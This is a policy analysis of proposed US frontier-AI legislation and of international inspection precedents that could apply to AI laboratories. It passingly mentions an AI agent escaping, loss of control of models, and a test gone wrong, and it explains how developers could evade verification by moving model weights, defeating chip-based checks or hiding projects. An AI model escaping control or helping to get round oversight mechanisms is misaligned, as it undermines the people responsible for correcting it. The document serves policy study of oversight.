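The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would give a Commerce Department official a small part of the neutral official's job. If someone in government thought a developer had removed too much from a published assessment, the Commerce official would have 30 days to rule on it. The bill would also give private inspectors with a government licence access to the largest developers' unredacted records, which no American law does now. But it would not require anyone to act on a report from the public, and it would not protect employees who report.

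By early December there were three newer proposals, none of which is law: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The bill uses the same computing threshold as California but sorts developers mainly by how much they spend (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

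| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verification organization |

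A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. This would reduce the advantage companies in California gain from making vague promises.

The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to open a confidential channel for reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. The form and any duty to respond would be much the same as California's, so the Under Secretary could lawfully ignore reports from the public.

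The federal channel would still be more useful than California's, because the bill defines an incident more broadly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore probably have qualified, and Hugging Face could have reported it. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it, starting when it knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

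State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports, apparently including those from the public. If the Under Secretary ignored a good tip, an attorney general might read it and sue. But dozens more offices could then hold a report that someone submitted in confidence.

A developer that broke these rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. If a company used a model for 60 days in breach of its framework, the maximum penalty would be $60 million. Under SB 53, a court that treated the same conduct as one violation could impose at most $1 million.

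### Licensed verification organizations

A very large developer would have to give its verification organization timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, as far as reasonably necessary. Refusing could cost it up to $1 million a day. The clause does not mention model weights or premises. "Systems" could cover the weights, but a developer might argue that it doesn't, because the bill names weights elsewhere, in a list of things that states could no longer make developers share with assessors.

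The developer could impose security rules if they were reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. For the annual auditors of large developers, the bill's examples of such rules include requiring auditors to read documents on site and limiting their note-taking. The verification organization would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could see.

The organization would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings before the government read them. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could also ask for the full report and the evidence behind it. This is much better than the usual private audit, although the developer would still choose and pay the organization.

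The verifier would apply an odd standard, judging whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. It could therefore approve quite a dangerous model because the model was very useful.

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the company had made recommended changes, or monitor a significant change in risk. This is the bill's closest equivalent to a compelled inspection. A report from the public could lead to an extra assessment, but the Under Secretary would not have to order one. The bill gives federal officials no power to enter a laboratory, issue subpoenas or test a model themselves, so they would depend on the verifier's work or on their existing powers.

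### The missing whistleblower protections

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft included whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, but the July bill has none.

The omission may result from how Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that they split it into separate bills so that each could go to the House committee responsible for its subject. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which does not normally handle employment law. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act could fill the gap, but Congress would have to pass both bills.

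It is unclear whether Trahan's revision restores the protections. Politico's account of her changes, as Lau and colleagues relay it, does not mention them.

### The newer proposals

According to Politico, Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

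Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work.

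Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the same week as the SAFE AI draft. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call SAFE AI and MONITOR the strongest and most comprehensive bills so far, and the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three.

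| Proposal and date | Who would check developers | Who could stop a model | Would stronger state laws survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July | Private auditors and licensed verification organizations | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Not on transparency, audits or incident reporting |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, by 4 December | A Commerce Department regulator, with audits | The government | Yes |
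| SAFE AI Act, draft of early December | A Commerce Department regulator, with outside reviewers | The government, in an emergency | Yes |
| MONITOR Act, early December | A Commerce Department regulator | The government, by refusing approval before release | Yes |

It is unclear how the three newer proposals would treat a report from the public, whether they would protect the person who made it, and whether officials could enter a laboratory or demand model weights. The same points are unclear for Anthropic's own draft bill.

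Several narrower proposals would not depend on reports. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models before they go on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance. Its last recorded action was its referral to a committee on 29 September 2025, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

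WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes three more proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask a federal standards agency for guidelines on finding and controlling AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance. In September, a bipartisan group of senators was also preparing a safety bill. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected it within days.

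### One report under each bill

Suppose an engineer at a very large developer discovers that her colleagues began using a new model internally before it underwent a cybersecurity test that the company's framework required. Nothing has gone wrong so far.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company has probably broken the law. The company must follow its own framework, which must cover how it uses test results to decide whether to use a model internally. But a skipped test is not a critical safety incident, so the engineer's report does not fit the public channel. She could write to the US Attorney General or to a state attorney general who has opted in, either of whom could sue but would not have to.

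The verification organization might be a better recipient for the engineer's evidence. It already has access to the company's test logs and staff. If new information leads it to decide that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must tell the Under Secretary within seven days. The company then has seven days to tell the organization what it will do about the problem, and the organization has another seven to say whether that is enough. If the evidence persuaded the organization, the government would have the finding, the company's response and the organization's assessment of that response within about four weeks.

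A verification organization would be a well-informed recipient for her report, but she would be taking a risk by approaching it. The bill would not protect insiders who do so, and California's whistleblower laws might not either, because the organization is a private body even with a federal licence. She would be safer if the organization asked to interview her first, since the company has to give it access to staff.

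The Secretary of Commerce could suspend internal use of the model only after determining that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A missing test result would rarely be enough to show that.

The revised FRONTIER Act would help the engineer more if the company were using the model to build its successor, because the new audit requirements might then apply. The skipped test would presumably also breach a mandatory framework under the SAFE AI Act and expose the company to a penalty. As in FRONTIER, the emergency power would not help, because the sponsors reserve it for a "serious and immediate danger".

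MONITOR could place the strictest limits on the company but apply them too late. If it requires approval only before release, the company could keep using the untested model internally for months. The engineer's report would become more useful once the company applied for approval, because officials could withhold approval until they saw the missing result.

Congress could fix most of this by adding a few sentences to the July text. They could open the public channel to reports that a developer has violated its framework, and require the Under Secretary to give insiders a reasoned answer. They could also list a credible report as a ground for an extra assessment, and protect employees who write to a verification organization.

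### Cost and trade secrets

Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put companies' trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The risk of leaks is real, but the July bill's security rules, which the company would write, address much of it.

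The cost looks modest for the companies involved. To count as very large, a developer must spend an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so verification costing $10 million a year would be 0.3% of that spending. The annual audit could be a bigger burden for a young company. If it had spent $1 billion but earned only $17 million a year, a $600,000 audit would take about 3.5% of its revenue.

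### Federal overreach

President Trump has argued that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that Congress can't rush AI legislation. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is the most obvious target for such criticism. The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a full finding, and without warning if the danger was too urgent to allow it. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

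The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. But the Commerce Department would hold the hearing, and courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for up to 45 days without an independent judge considering whether the evidence justified the order.

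The sponsors respond by pointing to the limits on the power. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office stresses that the Secretary must justify the order at the hearing, that a final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding, and that no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. That last limit would also bind the President, which might reassure companies that fear an improvised shutdown more than a regulated one.

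The Secretary might also do too little. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could ignore her advice about an emergency. The same department licenses exports of AI chips, so a Secretary who wanted the industry to grow might be slow to act on an unwelcome report.

### Regulatory capacity

The tests a regulator would rely on are immature. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, warned that the risk evaluations and audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules depend on methods that do not yet exist. The same objection applies to these bills.

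Supporters of private verifiers see this as a reason to license them. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that a few small groups such as METR do the strongest independent work and depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and that licensing would attract money and talent. Andrew Freedman, head of the advocacy group Fathom, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases.

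The July bill holds licensed verifiers accountable mainly by threatening their licences. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that was only careless might lose its licence but would not have to compensate the victims.

The system would also take a long time to start. If the bill became law in March 2027, the licensing rules would be due around September. Very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. The first assessments might therefore not begin until late 2028, about a year after the public channel opened.

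Another difficulty is that the July bill authorises no funding, and its fees cover only the cost of registering developers. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Under Secretary could be legally required to read companies' reports but have hardly any staff to read reports from the public.

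### State laws

Pre-emption, a federal law's power to override state laws, has caused the most opposition. The June draft would have banned state regulation of AI model development for three years. Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, called any attempt to restrict states "not acceptable". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve "as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

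Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single national framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave the United States behind China. Companies have a fair complaint if they must report the same incident to several states under different deadlines.

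The July bill narrowed the ban to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting but dropped the three-year limit. It would stop states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. California might argue that SB 53's duties are not new, but Trahan's office named SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets.

States would keep some powers over developers. Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI is based on general law, which the bill doesn't change. California could probably keep its whistleblower protections and its portal for the public, because the ban covers reports by developers, not reports about them. Bonta would lose his power to enforce SB 53's framework rules but could opt in to enforce the federal ones, which carry much larger penalties. If the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, though, Bonta's case would have to wait.

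All three newer proposals would let states keep stronger laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Deciding which law is stronger may be hard, since a state law could have a slower reporting deadline than the federal one but protect employees better. Congress could avoid some lawsuits by specifying that the laws be compared rule by rule.

### After the November elections

The bills already introduced face the same January deadline as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. That schedule now looks unlikely because the bill's two main sponsors disagree about the revision.

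From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, so Trahan would not need Obernolte there. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

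A veto is possible but not certain. The Trump administration negotiated the White House Accord, and Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act also suggests that some Republicans would accept binding rules if states could add their own.

Democrats have not settled who would write the bill. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, would not rule out a special committee on AI when asked in October, but that some incoming committee leaders want to protect their own jurisdictions. A new House caucus of more than two dozen members from both parties plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress. It could be a useful place to send a report, but a caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

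## Could one country demand an inspection in another?

Any law Congress passes will mainly give powers to American officials. A foreign government with suspicions about an American laboratory, as Australia's might have after the Medicare incident, would still have to request an inspection.

No treaty in force appears to give any state a right to inspect an AI laboratory in another. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which countries outside Europe can join, requires its members to report on how they apply it but doesn't let them inspect one another.

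The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, said that both governments would first need domestic rules making companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry also described a dialogue and a channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue was under way and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. None of these accounts mentions inspections. If Washington warned Beijing that an American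 AI agent had escaped, Chinese officials could ask what had happened but would have to trust the answer.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory, declared or not. Only a state can demand one, so an engineer or campaign group with evidence would have to persuade a government to act. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

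The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes how one state can request an inspection in another. The accusing state names the site, the rule it thinks the other state has broken and the information behind its suspicion. It sends the request to the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 41 member states, and to the organisation's Director-General, who must acknowledge it within an hour.

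The inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it within 12 hours. Under Article IX of the Convention, three-quarters of all Council members, or 31, must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An accused state would therefore need many allies on the Council to prevent an inspection.

The accused state learns the location of the site at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to enter the country. No inspector can be a national of the accusing state or the accused state. The accusing state may send an observer if the accused state agrees, but the observer can only make recommendations.

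The two sides may then argue about where the site begins. The accused state can accept the perimeter that the accuser drew or propose another that includes all of it. It must bring the inspectors to a perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, and negotiations there can last another 72 hours. In the meantime, the inspectors can film the exits, inspect departing vehicles within limits, and take air and soil samples outside the perimeter, but they can't search people who leave.

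The state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. With the 12 hours' notice added, that could give the site five days' warning. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees. The state can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets and take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way.

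The 1998 Act that applies the Convention in American law also lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A President who saw frontier AI as a strategic asset would probably want the same exception in an AI treaty, and China would presumably want one too.

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States has accused other members of violations, and Cuba has accused the United States of one at its Guantanamo Bay base, but neither demanded an inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the accused state may retaliate with one of its own. The accuser may also have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used the five days to clean up, it will look innocent. Governments can ask for clarification more quietly.

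The right to demand an inspection may deter violations even though nobody uses it. But some officials and analysts worried long ago that states would stop taking it seriously if nobody ever used it.

### North Korea and the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. A state can't order the agency to inspect another state, but it can give the agency intelligence about that state. The agency can then ask for a special inspection if it considers the information from that state inadequate.

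North Korea told the agency that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The agency's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more than once, and American satellite images showed two sites that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

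The agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal that June, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspection request did some good, since the refusal was a sign to other governments that North Korea probably had something to hide. But the inspectors couldn't force their way in, and other governments couldn't agree to put enough pressure on North Korea.

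In 1997 the IAEA's members responded to this case, and to the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, by approving a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. More than 140 states have since brought such a protocol into force. It lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places to look for undeclared material, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Because these visits are a normal part of the system, they are less accusatory than challenge inspections. An AI treaty would probably do better to copy this feature than the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge procedure, which has never been used.

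### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. Its inspectors had the legal right to go anywhere at any time, but Iraq hid weapons and documents from them, so UNSCOM depended on foreign governments for intelligence, equipment and staff.

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security and military communications. Richard Butler, who chaired UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone. By then the inspectors had left Iraq, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed the country in December 1998, and UNSCOM never returned.

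The Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give the body intelligence but get none back. That rule is sensible but can be difficult to enforce if an inspector is secretly loyal to a government.

Inspectors would be more tempted to break such a rule at an AI laboratory. An American inspecting an Iraqi missile factory was unlikely to learn how to build a better American missile, but a Chinese inspector at OpenAI, or an American one at DeepSeek, might learn something useful to a competitor at home.

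### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full AI treaty with inspections in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. It would therefore stop frontier developers from training new models of the kind they now sell.

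The draft would require governments to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. Inspectors could stay there continuously, install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the operator's reports. A training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval on site from both an American and a Chinese inspector. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

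Challenge inspections would mainly matter for sites that a government hadn't declared. "Credible information" about dangerous AI activity could trigger one, whether it came from a whistleblower, an intelligence agency or the treaty's own analysts. The host government would have to grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

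This procedure is faster than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but an executive council made up at first of the United States and China would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state doesn't get a vote. The draft would work much better against a third country that had joined the treaty than against the two countries with the most advanced AI.

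Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by relying on intelligence. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, and members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other lawful means of monitoring. The treaty's technical body would have to give the two countries everything it learned, unfiltered, which is nearly the opposite of Blix's rule. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither government would rely on anyone else's analysis. That is probably true, but other members might reasonably ask why their secrets should go to both superpowers.

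Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty, and they propose reaching it in stages. They also concede that verification could leak sensitive information, but they think a race to build superintelligence would be more dangerous.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how one state could check another's compliance with almost any rule on large-scale AI, such as a duty to test models before release. It defines large-scale as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. The working paper doesn't propose a particular treaty, and it had not been through formal peer review.

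Inspections would start from each state's regular declarations of its large computing clusters and their uses, rather than from accusations. The other side would check that the declared uses were real and within the rules, that the clusters weren't also used for anything else, and that no large cluster was missing from the list. If a result was ambiguous, the other side could ask for an explanation, investigate more closely or demand that a cluster pause.

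| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Record what the chips ran, for confidential checks | Attackers could probably defeat today's versions, and replacing insecure chips could cost over $100 billion |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Compare the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signs | Estimate how much work the chips did | They are imprecise, and a cheat might fake the records they support |
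| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Expose inconsistent accounts | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Find what a state hides | Other countries can't easily check it |

The paper leaves open who would do the checking. A government might start sooner and have its own intelligence agencies, while the accused state might more easily trust an international body. As a possible compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national office hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

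Inspections to find hidden clusters are only a supplement in this scheme, because a determined state could put a data centre underground or underwater, or split the work among many small sites. The scheme relies more on tracking chips from the factory to their destruction.

Several layers together could be much stronger than one. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 30% chance of catching a hidden project. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one of the six would catch it would be about 88%. But whistleblowing, interviews and much of the intelligence could fail together if a state gave the work to a small, closely watched team. If those three layers were worth only one, the chance would fall to about 76%. These layers may also weaken as AI does more of the research, because a future project may need far fewer people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting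 Microsoft's staff, and any of them might have talked.

### Who would protect a foreign whistleblower?

A person who reports a violation to another country's government has little protection today. The immunity in American trade-secret law covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not foreign ones. An engineer in San Francisco who gave secret test results to the Chinese embassy, even out of concern for safety, could face prosecution for economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison. An engineer in Beijing who gave such results to the American government would take at least as great a risk.

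Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear treaties have the same gap, since they don't protect informants from their own governments. Israel's treatment of Mordechai Vanunu shows what informants may face, although Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After Vanunu told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear programme in 1986, Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

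Their draft would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who gave another member, or the treaty's technical body, credible information in good faith. It would also protect their families. No member could fire, prosecute or imprison any of them for the disclosure, and mistreating them would itself break the treaty. Other members would offer asylum, travel documents and help leaving safely. The authors think the 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to cover these people, because it protects only those with a well-founded fear of persecution.

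A promise of asylum helps only someone who can leave the country. Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that a company or government couldn't easily stop employees from reaching them. If everyone attended, the meetings would also hide who had complained, as routine inspections do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. It suggests holding the interviews in neutral places and guaranteeing the staff's safety.

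Governments would worry that such a programme was a cover for recruiting spies. Scher and colleagues recognise that paying whistleblowers might look like paying citizens to defect. Limiting reports to agreed subjects and sending them to an international body first would reduce this worry but not remove it.

### How far the comparison with weapons holds

Large computing clusters are in some ways easier to find than chemical weapons, because they use a lot of power and few companies make the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find.

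Better training methods would make this harder. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A project that needed 10,000 chips today would need only about 370 after three years, which might be too few to find. This is why the paper's draft also restricts research into better methods. That rule is much more intrusive than a limit on chips, and harder to check.

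A bigger problem is that a developer could remove or hide evidence inside the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors some control over trucks leaving a site, but a terabyte of model weights could leave through a 10-gigabit network connection in about 13 minutes. Five days' warning would give a developer far more time than it needed to move them. The Convention also lets a site log off its computers to protect secrets, which at an AI laboratory could hide most of the evidence. Both proposals therefore include continuous monitoring, so that inspectors don't have to rely on what a site shows them after a warning.

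Inspecting an AI developer also carries a greater risk of helping a rival than inspecting most chemical plants. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could read training code and data on site but couldn't take away any data or storage devices. They could still remember an important design. Baker and colleagues suggest testing models on computers that both sides have secured, and releasing only a small amount of information, such as whether the model passed. If the test found something odd, human inspectors might need to see more, which would start to weaken the secrecy. AI inspectors could have their memories wiped afterwards, but Baker and colleagues aren't sure when such systems would be reliable enough.

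Some of this technology exists in an early form. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic that used security features in chips to test a model confidentially. But Anthropic was cooperating, and a government determined to cheat would be a much harder test. Baker and colleagues say that states will probably be able to get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers without much more research and testing. Nobody has shown that these methods would work across a large data centre whose owner was trying to defeat them.

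Even a perfect system of this kind could miss the incidents that have caused the most alarm in 2026, because it would look for thousands of chips running for months. A test that goes wrong over a few days, like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face, might be too small to count.

For incidents like that, a more modest agreement might help sooner. The affected state could ask the developer's government to preserve the logs immediately, inspect the laboratory itself and let a foreign observer see the result. This would avoid the need for a foreign inspection team, but the developer's government would need its own power to inspect, which the United States has not yet created for frontier laboratories.
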